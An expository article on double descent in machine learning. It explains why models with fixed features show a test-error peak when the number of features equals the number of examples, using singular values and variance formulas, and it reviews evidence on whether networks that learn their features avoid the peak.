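# Double descent in models with fixed features and in models that learn their features

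## Double descent and the two kinds of model

Double descent is a pattern in which a machine-learning model's error on new data falls as the model grows, climbs to a peak at about the size where the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again, often to a lower level than before. Linear regression and other models that fit weights to fixed features, meaning a fixed set of quantities computed from the input, show the pattern reliably. In neural networks and boosted trees, which also learn their features during training, the peak is often faint or missing. Researchers still disagree about whether the two kinds of model really differ and, if so, why.

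### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

A supervised learning method starts from n training examples, each an input x (say, the pixels of a scanned digit) with a label y (which digit it is). Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the training error, the average loss over those n examples. The loss may be the squared difference between prediction and label, or 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Users care about the test error, the average loss on new examples from the same source.

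Statisticians traditionally explain test error through bias and variance. Imagine collecting many training sets of the same size and fitting the model afresh to each. Bias is the gap between the average of the resulting predictions and the truth. Variance is the scatter of the predictions around their own average. For squared loss, the expected test error splits exactly:

expected test error = bias² + variance + noise

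Noise here means random variation in the labels that no model can predict. A model with few weights has high bias because it cannot express the real pattern. Adding weights lowers the bias but raises the variance, because the model starts to fit random details of its particular training set. As the model grows, the total error follows a U-shaped curve, and models past the minimum overfit.

By this reasoning a model with zero training error should predict badly. Yet practitioners routinely train large neural networks until they fit every training example, and the networks predict well.

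### Past the point of exact fit

Fitting the training data exactly is called interpolation, and the interpolation threshold is the smallest model size at which a given training procedure achieves it. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the U-shaped curve of test error past this threshold. In one experiment, they took 10,000 images of handwritten digits and computed N random Fourier features from each. These features are wave-shaped functions of the pixels, with frequencies drawn at random beforehand. They then fitted one weight per feature for each of the ten digits. Test error followed the U while N was small and peaked at N = 10,000, the number of images, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell again and ended below the bottom of the U.

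Models to the right of the threshold all have zero training error, but the larger ones predict better because of which exact fit the procedure selects. Suppose there is one training example, with feature values (1, 1) and label 2. The weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) both fit it, but the second vector is shorter, with length 1.41 against 2. It is the shortest vector that fits, which is called the minimum-norm solution. Belkin and colleagues always chose the minimum-norm solution. A larger model has more exact fits to choose from, and the shortest of them tends to give a smoother function. When they fitted ten data points, the weight vector had a length of about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000 features (after scaling for the number of features). The peak itself comes from an instability in least-squares fitting when the numbers of features and examples are equal.

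Experimenters can also favour short weight vectors explicitly, by adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss. This is called a ridge penalty in linear regression and usually weight decay in neural networks. A penalised model is less flexible than its number of weights suggests, so statisticians measure its flexibility by its effective number of parameters. A strong penalty can prevent the model from interpolating the training data and flatten the peak in test error.

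### Model size, training time and amount of data

Quantities other than model size can also move a model across the threshold. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error. They conjectured that test error behaves unusually wherever this number is close to n. Three kinds of curve follow from this conjecture.

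Model-wise double descent appears as the model grows. Nakkiran and colleagues varied the width of a ResNet18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, and trained each version for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) on small photographs in ten classes. They had deliberately corrupted 15% of the labels. Random error in the training labels, whether natural or added by an experimenter, is called label noise, and it makes the peak much easier to see.

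Epoch-wise double descent appears in a single large model during training. Test error falls, rises around the time the model fits the training set, and falls again if training continues.

The sample-wise form appears when the model stays the same and the training set grows. More data raises the size a model needs to interpolate, so it can move a model that was well past the threshold back to the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues found that some sizes of German-to-English translation network did worse when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of how error depends on the amount of data, gives "peaking" as an older name for this effect. Without a qualifier, "double descent" usually means the model-wise form.

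### One network, frozen and then trained

A feature is a number computed from the input, which the model's last step multiplies by a weight and adds to the others. A two-layer neural network makes this explicit:

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + a_hφ(w_h·x)

Each of the h neurons in the hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs, using its own weights wᵢ, and passes it through a simple function φ. A common choice for φ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The neurons' outputs are the features, the aᵢ are the weights on them, and h is the width of the network.

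A model has fixed features if training changes only how it weights them. For example, a network with one neuron, first-layer weights w = (0.6, −0.8) and output weight a = 1 computes the feature 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 for the input x = (2, 1). Its prediction is also 0.4, which is 1.6 below the label of 2. If the first layer is frozen, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size 0.1, changes only a, from 1 to 1.064. The feature stays at 0.4, as it would for any label. If the frozen first-layer weights are random, as they usually are, the network is a random-feature model. The random Fourier model above is an example.

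If the first layer is also trained, the same step changes the weight a as before but also moves w to (0.92, −0.64). The same input now produces a feature of 1.2, so the label has changed the feature itself. Over many steps and examples, such updates can turn a neuron towards whatever aspect of the input predicts the label, and the network has then learned features.

Fitting a network with frozen features is a linear regression problem, which has an exact formula for its solution. There is no such formula for a network that learns its features, and the result depends on the starting weights, the step size and when training stops.

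A decision tree sorts inputs into leaves through a series of yes-or-no splits, and each leaf acts as a feature that equals one for the inputs that reach it and zero for the rest. These features are learned because the algorithm uses the labels to choose the splits.

Tree ensembles are harder to classify. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees, so its features keep changing during training. A random forest averages trees grown independently. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, group random forests with constant-feature models and boosting with neural networks, even though both kinds of ensemble use labels to choose their splits. A claim that "tree models" belong to one group therefore needs checking for the specific kind of ensemble.

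### Lazy training

A network can have a trainable hidden layer and still behave as though its features were fixed. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, analysed this case. Near its starting weights w₀, a smooth model h(w) is close to a linear approximation:

h(w) ≈ h(w₀) + Dh(w₀)(w − w₀)

Dh(w₀) contains the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, evaluated at the starting weights w₀. These derivatives depend on the input and the starting weights but not on the labels, so they act as fixed features with coefficients w − w₀. Training is lazy when the linear approximation stays accurate throughout training. For a two-layer network, this approximation is itself a random-feature model.

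Training is called lazy when a network fits the data while its features barely change, and a large output scale can cause this. If the experimenter multiplies the network's output by a large factor α, a change in the weights of order 1/α is enough to fit the labels, and a change that small hardly alters the features. Large starting weights can have the same effect, as can great width under some common ways of scaling the output. When the hidden layers change substantially, the network is in the feature-learning regime. Chizat and colleagues found that deep image-recognition networks lost accuracy as training became lazy, so lazy training is unlikely to explain why such networks work well in practice. Because a lazily trained network keeps its features nearly fixed, a peak in its test error is evidence about models with fixed features, whatever its architecture.

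### From linear classifiers to a general claim

The peak was observed three decades before it was named. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to experiments that Vallet and co-workers published in 1989 on linear classifiers that used the minimum-norm solution (then known as the pseudo-inverse solution). In a conference paper that year, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, Vallet, Cailton and Refregier (1989) described how such a classifier does very well on its training patterns but relatively poorly on others. They linked this to the spread of the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which measure how much the data vary in different directions.

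Physicists took up the problem at about the same time. Opper and colleagues proved in 1990 that, in certain settings with very many inputs, the pseudo-inverse classifier improves as soon as the ratio of examples to inputs moves away from one in either direction. Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, solved the training dynamics of a simple linear model and found a sharp transition at the same ratio. In 2000 Duin plotted error against the number of features on real data and obtained curves much like modern double descent curves. His linear support vector machine, a classifier that seeks the widest margin between classes, showed no peak on the same kind of plot, so fixed features did not guarantee a peak.

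Belkin and colleagues named the pattern double descent in 2019 and claimed that it occurs much more broadly. They reported it for random features, two-layer neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, on data that included images, speech and text. They also suggested that earlier researchers had overlooked it. Loog and colleagues disputed that, but acknowledged that the new findings went well beyond linear classifiers.

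### What "easier to observe" could mean

The broad claim needs qualifying because double descent is harder to observe in models that learn their features. Sa-Couto, Ramos and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning*, distinguished models that fit a linear layer on top of a predefined transformation from neural networks, which learn both together. They wrote that the full curve is "much easier to observe" in the former. Allerbo and Schön (2026) similarly called the phenomenon "much less obvious" when features change during training. Belkin and colleagues had themselves warned that the curve is difficult to observe in neural networks. Mathematicians can rigorously characterise the peak in linear, random-feature and kernel models but have no complete account for deep networks, according to Huang and Deng (2026) in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens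 of Statistical Physics*.

"Less obvious" is ambiguous in a way that affects how to interpret the evidence. It could mean that models with learned features have no peak, so test error would fall steadily with size, or level off, even in a dense sweep of sizes that crosses the interpolation threshold.

Alternatively, the peak may exist but be too small to notice. Nakkiran and colleagues saw something like this when they trained ResNets on the ten-class photographs with clean labels. Test error only plateaued around the threshold, and the plateau grew into a peak as they added label noise. On a similar dataset with a hundred classes, a peak appeared without added noise.

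The peak could also occur at a model size that nobody tested. Belkin and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 4,000 digit images with ten classes, and observed the threshold at about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 weights. Each hidden neuron in that network adds 795 weights, so the threshold falls at a width of about 50. With the first layer frozen, the same network would reach its threshold at a width of about 4,000. A sweep designed for one case could miss the peak in the other, particularly as the peak in trained networks occupies a narrow range of sizes. For large datasets, the threshold may be at a larger size than people can train. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network might need around a billion weights to interpolate ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand classes, and many of the networks then used on it were smaller.

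### Four views

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, give mathematical grounds for thinking that the peak in test error occurs when a model fits weights on fixed features, and vanishes when the hidden layer is trained instead. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that, outside deep learning, the second descent appears only because experimenters change how the model grows partway along the curve. Sa-Couto and colleagues suspect a similar switch in Belkin's neural-network experiments. Nakkiran and colleagues hold that networks that learn features also peak, and report peaks in convolutional networks, ResNets and transformers. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, contend that the penalties and early stopping used in ordinary training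 hide the peak, which would explain why studies of how language and vision models improve with size generally do not find one.

Some of these views are compatible, since a network could show a peak after prolonged training without penalties and no peak after ordinary training. They differ on whether the peak shrinks when an experimenter changes only the amount of feature learning, and on whether it disappears when the horizontal axis shows something other than the number of weights.

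## Why fixed-feature models peak when parameters equal data points

Researchers agree that test error in models with fixed features peaks because the least-squares solution becomes extremely sensitive to small errors in the labels. This happens when the number of features p is close to the number of training examples n.

### Least squares and singular values

Let X be a table with one row for each training example and one column for each feature, and let y be the list of labels. Least squares finds the weights b that bring the predictions Xb as close as possible to y. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix, shows what this involves. It writes X as a sum of r pieces, where r is the smaller of n and p:

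X = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s_r u_r v_rᵀ

Each vᵢ is a direction in the space of weights, and each uᵢ is a pattern across the training examples. Both have length 1. If the weights move one unit along vᵢ, the predictions for the training examples move sᵢ units along uᵢ. The number sᵢ is a singular value. To reproduce the part of the labels that lies along uᵢ, the weights must move by that part divided by sᵢ:

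b = (u₁·y / s₁)v₁ + … + (u_r·y / s_r)v_r

When p is larger than n, this formula gives the minimum-norm solution, because its weights have no component in any direction that leaves the training predictions unchanged.

Dividing by a small singular value magnifies label noise. Suppose two examples have feature values (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), both with label 2. The weights (2, 0) fit them exactly and predict 2 for a new input (1, −1). If noise raises the second label to 2.1, the only exact fit becomes (1, 1), and the prediction for the new input drops to 0. The feature matrix has singular values of about 2.05 and 0.049, and dividing by the smaller one turns a label error of 0.1 into a weight change of length 1.41.

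Adding a third feature makes the fit less sensitive to label errors. If the feature equals 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, the smaller singular value rises to about 0.65. The same label error then moves the minimum-norm weights by only about 0.1, because a small change in the new feature's weight is enough to fit the error.

### Why the instability is worst at p = n

As in the small example, the smallest singular value of X is generally at its minimum when p = n. While p is below n, it is the shortest length that Xb can have when b has length 1. Adding a feature keeps every earlier b available, with a weight of zero on the new feature, and allows others, so the shortest length can only fall or stay the same. From p = n onwards, the smallest singular value is the shortest length that Xᵀu can have, where u is a vector of length 1 with one entry per example. Each new feature adds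 an entry to Xᵀu, which cannot shorten it, so the smallest singular value cannot fall.

The smallest singular value is therefore lowest at p = n, as long as no example or feature is a linear combination of the others. How low it gets depends on the features. For independent standard normal features, it is close to |√n − √p| when n and p are large. With 100 examples, that is about 2.9 for 50 features, 0.5 for 90 and 4.1 for 200.

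At p = n, only one weight vector fits the training data exactly. Beyond n, many do, and the minimum-norm rule selects the shortest. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) give an intuitive reason why this vector generally gets shorter as p grows. With more columns in X, the fit can spread the same labels over more weights and keep each weight smaller, much as if a penalty on large weights were slowly increasing. An explicit ridge penalty also flattens the peak, because it keeps the fit from dividing by numbers close to zero. Curth and colleagues treat the point where minimum-norm selection begins as a change in how the model grows, but they do not dispute the algebra.

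### The variance formula

Label noise with variance σ² adds that much variance to each u·y, and so adds σ²/sᵢ² to the weight along vᵢ. If the features are independent and each has variance 1, an error in any direction of the weights costs the same on new inputs. The variance of the predictions is then σ² times the sum of all the 1/sᵢ². Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, derives the limit of this sum for large n and p. With g = p/n,

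variance = σ² × min(g, 1) / |1 − g|

For σ² = 1, the variance rises from 1 at g = 0.5 to 9 at g = 0.9, and it is 10 at g = 1.1, just past the threshold. It falls back to 1 at g = 2, so a model with twice as many features as examples has the same variance as one with half as many. At g = 5, the variance is 0.25.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved an exact version for any n and p with normally distributed features, and counting dimensions explains it. When p exceeds n, the sum of the 1/sᵢ² equals the sum of 1/ρ² over the examples, where ρ is the length of the part of an example's feature vector that is perpendicular to the other examples' feature vectors. Those n − 1 vectors span n − 1 of the p dimensions and leave p − n + 1, so ρ² is a sum of p − n + 1 squared normal numbers. The average of 1/ρ² is then 1/(p − n − 1), so the average of the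 sum over all n examples is n/(p − n − 1).

Below the threshold, the same counting argument applies to features instead of examples and gives p/(n − p − 1). In both cases the variance is large when few dimensions lie outside the span of the other features or examples. When p is n − 1, n or n + 1, the error averaged over training sets is infinite. The error from any single training set is still finite, but extreme values are too common for the average to converge.

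### Bias and where the second descent ends

Falling variance explains the second descent, but rising bias limits how far the error falls. The minimum-norm weights are a linear combination of the n training examples, so beyond the threshold they lie in an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional weight space and miss any part of the true weights outside it. If the features are independent and have equal variance, this subspace captures on average a fraction n/p of the true weights' squared length, r². The squared bias is then r²(1 − 1/g), where g = p/n, and it grows as features are added.

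Suppose that r² is five times the noise variance. In units of that variance, the total error is 1 at g = 0.5, about 10.5 at g = 1.1 and 3.5 at g = 2. It then climbs to 4.25 at g = 5 and approaches 5, the error of a model that always predicts zero, as g grows. Hastie and colleagues showed that in this setting the second descent never reaches an error as low as the minimum below the threshold, whatever the strength of the signal.

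Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, points out a flaw in treating this calculation's results for different values of p as one curve. Each value of p describes a different problem, with its own true weights spread over exactly p features, but enlarging a model leaves the problem unchanged. He obtained a double descent curve on a fixed problem by projecting the inputs onto a growing number of random directions.

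On a fixed problem, a model that uses only some of the relevant features misses part of the signal. With independent features, the missing part acts on the fit exactly like extra label noise, and the fit amplifies it in the same way. A new feature that carries signal therefore reduces the noise that the fit has to cope with. Belkin, Hsu and Xu give the error when the response depends on D features and the model uses p of them, with p at least n + 2:

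error = S_in × (1 − n/p) + (S_out + σ²) × (1 + n/(p − n − 1))

Here S_in is the signal in the features the model uses, and S_out is the signal in the features it leaves out. When the model picks its features at random, using all D features gives a lower error than using p features, for any p up to n, if the ratio of total signal to noise exceeds D/(D − n − 1). With D = 100 features and n = 40 examples, the ratio must exceed about 1.7.

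Hastie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion under different assumptions. When the model omits enough of the signal, and the signal is stronger than the noise, the error can be lowest at some p greater than n, although it rises again if p keeps growing. The result differs most when every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden quantities. Each new feature then improves the estimate of those quantities, and in natural settings the error keeps falling as p grows past the threshold, as it does in large neural networks.

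*Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2026) derives the exact error for inputs with a few dominant directions, in which they vary most. Whether fitting the noise is harmless or catastrophic depends on how strong those directions are, how well the labels align with them, and p/n.

### Random features

In plain linear regression the features are the inputs, so adding parameters means changing the data. A random-feature model can add features while the data stay the same. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2020) calculated this model's exact test error in the limit where the input dimension d, the number of random features and the number of examples all grow in proportion.

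The error peaks when the number of features equals the number of examples, as in the experiment on handwritten digits. Without a penalty, the error at the peak is infinite in the limit. The peak appears even when the labels have no noise, because a finite set of random features cannot reproduce the target exactly, and the part it misses acts like noise.

Mei and Montanari compared three targets, using 300 examples with 100 inputs each. One was a linear function of the inputs plus label noise of variance 0.5. The other two had no label noise but included a curved term of the same variance. The three test-error curves almost coincided. When the numbers of features and examples are proportional to the number of inputs, the model learns only the linear part of the target, and the curved remainder behaves like random error.

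Beyond the threshold, bias and variance both fall steadily as features are added, whereas in linear regression with independent features, bias rises. In the cases Mei and Montanari plotted, error was lowest with far more features than examples, and this required no special assumption about omitted signal.

Hastie and colleagues studied random features by passing normally distributed inputs through a random frozen layer with a purely nonlinear φ. They found that the error matched that of ordinary linear regression with the same number of normal features. The simple variance formula therefore works well for some models that look much more complicated.

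The location of the peak does not depend on the proportional limit either. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, let the numbers of features and examples grow as arbitrary powers of d and again found the peak where the two are equal. On one side of the peak, with far more features than examples, the error is the same as with infinitely many features, and the shortage of data limits accuracy. On the other side, with far more examples than features, the error is the same as with unlimited data.

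### Noise, sampling and initialisation

Mei and Montanari found that bias becomes infinite at the threshold, while in linear regression only variance does. The results differ because Mei and Montanari averaged the predictions over label noise alone, so their bias term includes the effects of the particular random first layer.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, separated these effects in the same kind of model. Label-noise variance is how much the predictions change if only the errors in the labels change. Initialisation variance is how much the noise-averaged predictions change from one random first layer to another on the same inputs. Sampling variance is what remains when the training inputs change, after an average over both noise and first layers. Bias is the error that survives all three averages. Because of the order of the averages, any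 fluctuation that needs both a particular dataset and a particular first layer counts as initialisation variance.

They calculated each part with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, and the results closely matched simulations with 200 inputs. Without a penalty, label-noise variance and initialisation variance become infinite at the threshold and fall steadily beyond it. Sampling variance and bias stay finite, with a kink at the threshold and a plateau beyond it. So the peak and the whole second descent come from label noise and the random first layer.

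This predicts the effect of training many models on the same data, each with its own random first layer, and averaging their predictions. Averaging removes initialisation variance and reduces the part of the label-noise variance that depends on the first layer. D'Ascoli and colleagues found that the peak shrinks as the number of models grows. With infinitely many models, adding features beyond the threshold doesn't change the error. Adding random features to a single model does part of the same averaging.

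### Features in the best order

All these models use many features that are individually weak and chosen without regard to the labels. Belkin, Hsu and Xu tested how much this matters by adding the same 100 features in two different orders. One order is random. The other, which they call "prescient", puts the most useful features first, as if an expert had known their true weights in advance. The table gives the test error from their formula for 40 examples, a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. In the prescient case, the squared true weights fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

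| Features used | Random order | Most useful first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 1.94 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When features are added in random order, each new feature below the threshold adds too little signal to make up for the added variance, so the error rises from the start. The best model uses all 100 features. When the most useful features are added first, the best model uses 14 and has less than a fifth of the error of the best random-order model. The error still peaks at 40 features, where its average is infinite in both columns. The peak is narrower, though, because little signal remains outside the model to act as noise, and in the second descent the error stays well above its first minimum.

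With a good order of features, there is thus no reason to go past the threshold, but the peak remains. Models that learn their features also favour useful ones, but they must find them from the same noisy labels, and the formula leaves out the error this adds.

Low-variance features can also be useful. Xu and Hsu (2019), in *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression*, added features in order of decreasing variance, with true weights drawn at random so that every feature mattered a little. Without label noise, the error still showed double descent, and the model with all the features always beat the best model below the threshold. For example, if the j-th feature has variance 1/j and there are 30 examples for every 100 features, their formulas give an error of about 3.4 at the first minimum and 2.1 with all the features. With enough label noise, the best choice is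 instead to use almost no features.

### Principal component regression

Principal component regression avoids the peak by leaving out the small singular values of X. It regresses the labels on the inputs' positions along the k directions in which the training inputs vary most. These directions correspond to the k largest singular values, so the method never divides by a number close to zero. The components depend on the inputs but not on the labels, so they are not learned features in the sense used here.

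Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024), in *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, proved that the peak disappears for data in which a few hidden factors produce both the label and many measurements, with noise added. Their main example has 10 factors. Their formula for the variance has one part for the components that match real factors and another for components that contain only background noise. When k, the number of components kept, is no larger than the number of factors, the second part is zero and the error passes p = n without a spike. Keeping more components raises the variance.

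The method can estimate components incorrectly. In the same setting, if a factor's variance is less than 1 + √(p/n) times the background variance, the estimated component is orthogonal to the true one in the limit. With four measurements per example, this threshold is three times the background variance.

Xu and Hsu found double descent in principal component regression. They let the number of components grow past the number of examples and assumed that the analyst knows the true directions. Gedon and colleagues' title may seem to contradict this finding, but they estimated the directions from the data and, in the cases without a peak, kept the number of components small while the number of raw measurements grew. Their regression step fits only one weight per component, so the number of raw measurements overstates the size of the model.

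### Peaks away from p = n

The rule that the peak falls at p = n depends on assumptions, two of which Li and Sonthalia (2023) name in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*. The labels must spread evenly over the singular directions, and the average of the inverse squared singular values must be largest at p = n. They broke each condition in turn with a linear model, and each time the peak moved to fewer features than examples.

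Mixing ordinary random examples with examples that all lie along one fixed direction breaks the second condition. The peak then occurs when p/n, the ratio of features to examples, equals the share of ordinary examples. With 800 ordinary examples and 200 along the fixed direction, the peak is at 800 features. The 200 examples constrain the fit in only one direction, so the model in effect has about 800 informative examples.

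Their other model has noise in the inputs, a single direction that determines the labels, and a ridge penalty of strength μ². If the number of features stays fixed while the number of examples changes, the test error peaks at p/n = 1/(1 + μ²), which is 0.5 when μ = 1. If the number of examples stays fixed instead and μ is large, the length of the weight vector still peaks but the test error does not, so a long weight vector is not enough to produce a peak in the test error.

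Choosing data points carefully does not always prevent the peak either. In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) reconstructed maps of sea surface temperature, each with 44,219 locations, from a few sensor readings. They described each map as a mixture of 100 standard patterns and estimated the amount of each pattern by least squares. The sensors correspond to training examples and the patterns to features. Without a penalty, the error often spiked at about 100 sensors, even when an algorithm had placed the sensors to capture as much variation as possible with little overlap. In some set-ups the spike came with fewer sensors.

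Klishin and colleagues ran all 16 combinations of four design choices and found that a spike occurs only when both the readings contain something the patterns cannot explain, such as measurement noise or fine detail in the map, and the least-squares step divides by a number close to zero. When the maps contained only the 100 patterns and the readings had no noise, 100 or more sensors recovered the maps perfectly.

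## The view that learning the features removes the peak

With fixed features, the peak comes from a least-squares fit that divides by numbers close to zero when there are as many features as examples. A network that also trains its hidden layer solves a different problem, so it need not have the peak. Ba and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case that it does not. They trained either the first or the second layer of a two-layer network on the same data. When they trained the second layer, the test error peaked where the width h equalled the number of examples n, but when they trained the first, it did not depend on the width.

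### One network trained in two ways

The network is f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a_hφ(w_h·x), as before. Its d inputs are independent normal variables with variance 1. The label is a linear function of the inputs, with true weights of length r, plus noise of variance σ². Ba and colleagues trained the network by gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, with no penalty on large weights.

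They calculated the test error in the limit where n, d and h grow in proportion. In this limit, the error depends only on the ratios d/n and h/n and on the strengths of the signal and noise. Raising h/n corresponds to making the model larger while keeping the data the same.

Ba and colleagues looked for two signs of double descent, a very large error near h = n and a falling error beyond it, but did not require a first descent. Their errors measure the distance from the true function, so they leave out the noise in new labels, which would add σ² to every model's error.

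If only the second layer is trained, the network is a random-feature model, and gradient flow from zero converges to the minimum-norm solution on its h features.

### Why width makes no difference in a linear network

The proof is simplest when φ does nothing, so that φ(z) = z. The network then computes b·x, where

b = a₁w₁ + … + a_h w_h

At any width, the network is a linear function of the inputs, and training only decides which b it reaches.

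Hold the second-layer weights aᵢ fixed and start every wᵢ at zero. Let e₁, …, e_n be the current errors on the training examples, each the label minus the prediction. Gradient flow moves wᵢ at the rate

aᵢ × (e₁x₁ + … + e_n x_n)/n

The sum over examples is the same for every neuron, and only the multiplier aᵢ differs. Since all the neurons start at zero, at every moment in training wᵢ = aᵢv for a shared vector v. The rows of the first-layer weight matrix are all multiples of v, so the matrix has rank one.

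Substituting wᵢ = aᵢv gives b = (a₁² + … + a_h²)v. So b moves in the direction of the same sum over examples, at a speed proportional to a₁² + … + a_h². Plain linear regression on the raw inputs would move b along the same path. Width affects only the speed, and if the squares of the aᵢ always add up to one, it doesn't affect the speed either.

Every change in b is a weighted sum of training inputs, so b stays in the space they span. If d is larger than n, the only vector in that space that fits the data exactly is the minimum-norm solution. If d is smaller than n, b reaches the ordinary least-squares solution.

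For instance, the earlier case of a single training example with inputs (1, 1) and label 2 has minimum-norm weights (1, 1). A network with one neuron and a = 1 ends with w = (1, 1). A network with two neurons and a = (0.6, 0.8) ends with w₁ = (0.6, 0.6) and w₂ = (0.8, 0.8). Its overall weights are 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = (1, 1), so the two networks make the same prediction for every input.

A network with a frozen first layer does not have this freedom, because b must be a combination of h random vectors. When h is smaller than d, the network cannot represent most linear functions.

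### A worked case

Write c for d/n and s for h/n. When there are more inputs than examples, so that c > 1, Ba and colleagues' formulas for the linear network are:

frozen first layer, s < 1: error = r²(c − s)/(c(1 − s)) + σ²s/(1 − s)

frozen first layer, s > 1: error = r²s(c − 1)/(c(s − 1)) + σ²(1/(c − 1) + 1/(s − 1))

trained first layer, any s: error = r²(c − 1)/c + σ²/(c − 1)

The first term in each formula is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Suppose there are twice as many inputs as examples, the signal is r² = 1 and the noise variance is 1/16.

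| h/n | Frozen: bias² | Frozen: variance | Frozen: error | Trained: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.06 | 1.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 5.50 | 0.56 | 6.06 | 0.56 |
| 1.1 | 5.50 | 0.69 | 6.19 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. The frozen network has this same error at zero width, and its error rises with every added neuron until h = n, so its curve has no first descent. Beyond the peak, its error is 0.5625 × h/(h − n). This falls below 1 only when h exceeds about 2.3n, and it approaches the trained network's error only as the width goes to infinity.

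In this setting, training the first layer therefore gives the same predictor at every width as regression on the raw inputs. The trained network does better than one that first compresses the inputs through a random layer.

The frozen linear network has no peak at h = n when there are fewer inputs than examples. Its h features are all linear combinations of d inputs, so once h reaches d, the fit is ordinary least squares on those inputs and the error stays constant. With a nonlinear φ, the features are generally linearly independent, and the peak returns. Ba and colleagues showed that the variance of a frozen nonlinear network peaks at h = n for every ratio of inputs to examples, whatever function generated the labels.

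### Nonlinear networks with small starting weights

For a nonlinear φ, no formula gives the point where gradient flow on the first layer ends. Ba and colleagues therefore studied two extreme sizes of starting weights, for which they could approximate the whole training path. In both cases, each second-layer weight stays at 1/√h or −1/√h, chosen at random.

In the first case, the starting weights shrink as the network grows, with a variance slightly smaller than 1/(dh). The theorem requires φ to be smooth and increasing, with a slope that is nonzero at the origin and levels off quickly on both sides. The sigmoid and softplus both qualify. Softplus is a smoothed version of the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

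The proof compares three training paths: the real one, one that starts from zero, and one that starts from zero with φ replaced by its tangent line at the origin, which makes the network linear. Each of the h neurons has to supply only a small share of the prediction, so the inputs to φ stay close to zero, where φ and its tangent line are nearly equal. The three paths therefore stay close together until the linear network has almost finished training. As a result, the nonlinear network ends with the error of the minimum-norm solution on the raw inputs, at any ratio of width to examples.

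The theorem does not cover the ReLU, which is not differentiable at the origin. For the ReLU, Ba and colleagues give a heuristic argument that the error again does not depend on the width, assuming a training set in which every input x also appears as −x. They also ran simulations in which one ReLU network learned labels generated by another. As the width varied, the error peaked when they trained the second layer but not when they trained the first.

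### Nonlinear networks with large starting weights

In the second case the starting weights are larger than is usual in practice. Each neuron moves very little compared with its starting size, so training is lazy and amounts to linear regression on the derivatives of the output. There is one derivative for each first-layer weight, so the regression has d × h features:

aᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x) xⱼ

where φ′ is the slope of φ and xⱼ is one of the inputs.

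Ba and colleagues proved that the error does not depend on the width here either, so there is no peak at h = n, even though this is again a minimum-norm fit on fixed features. One reason is that the regression has a feature for every adjustable weight. With 1,000 examples, 2,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, it has two million features, so it is far from the point where the numbers of features and examples are equal.

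The other reason is the nonlinearity. To fit the labels, the regression has to invert an n × n matrix of similarities between the training examples. After division by d, this matrix is approximately

b₀² XXᵀ/d + b₁² I

where X is the table of inputs, b₀ is the average slope of φ over normally distributed inputs, b₁² is the variance of that slope, and I is the identity matrix. The second term adds b₁² to every eigenvalue, exactly as a ridge penalty would. For softplus, b₀² is 0.25 and b₁² is about 0.043. No eigenvalue can come close to zero, so the variance stays finite even when d = n, where the network with small starting weights has infinite variance.

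The theorem also assumes that the neurons come in pairs whose outputs cancel, so that the untrained network outputs zero. Without the pairing, the starting output acts like extra label noise. In simulations, the extra noise raised the error but did not make it depend on the width.

Small starting weights never give a higher bias than large ones, because they let the neurons align with the labels. But they also let the network fit more of the noise.

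### How much credit feature learning deserves

In the lazy case the features barely change, yet there is still no peak at h = n, so a network can avoid that peak without learning features.

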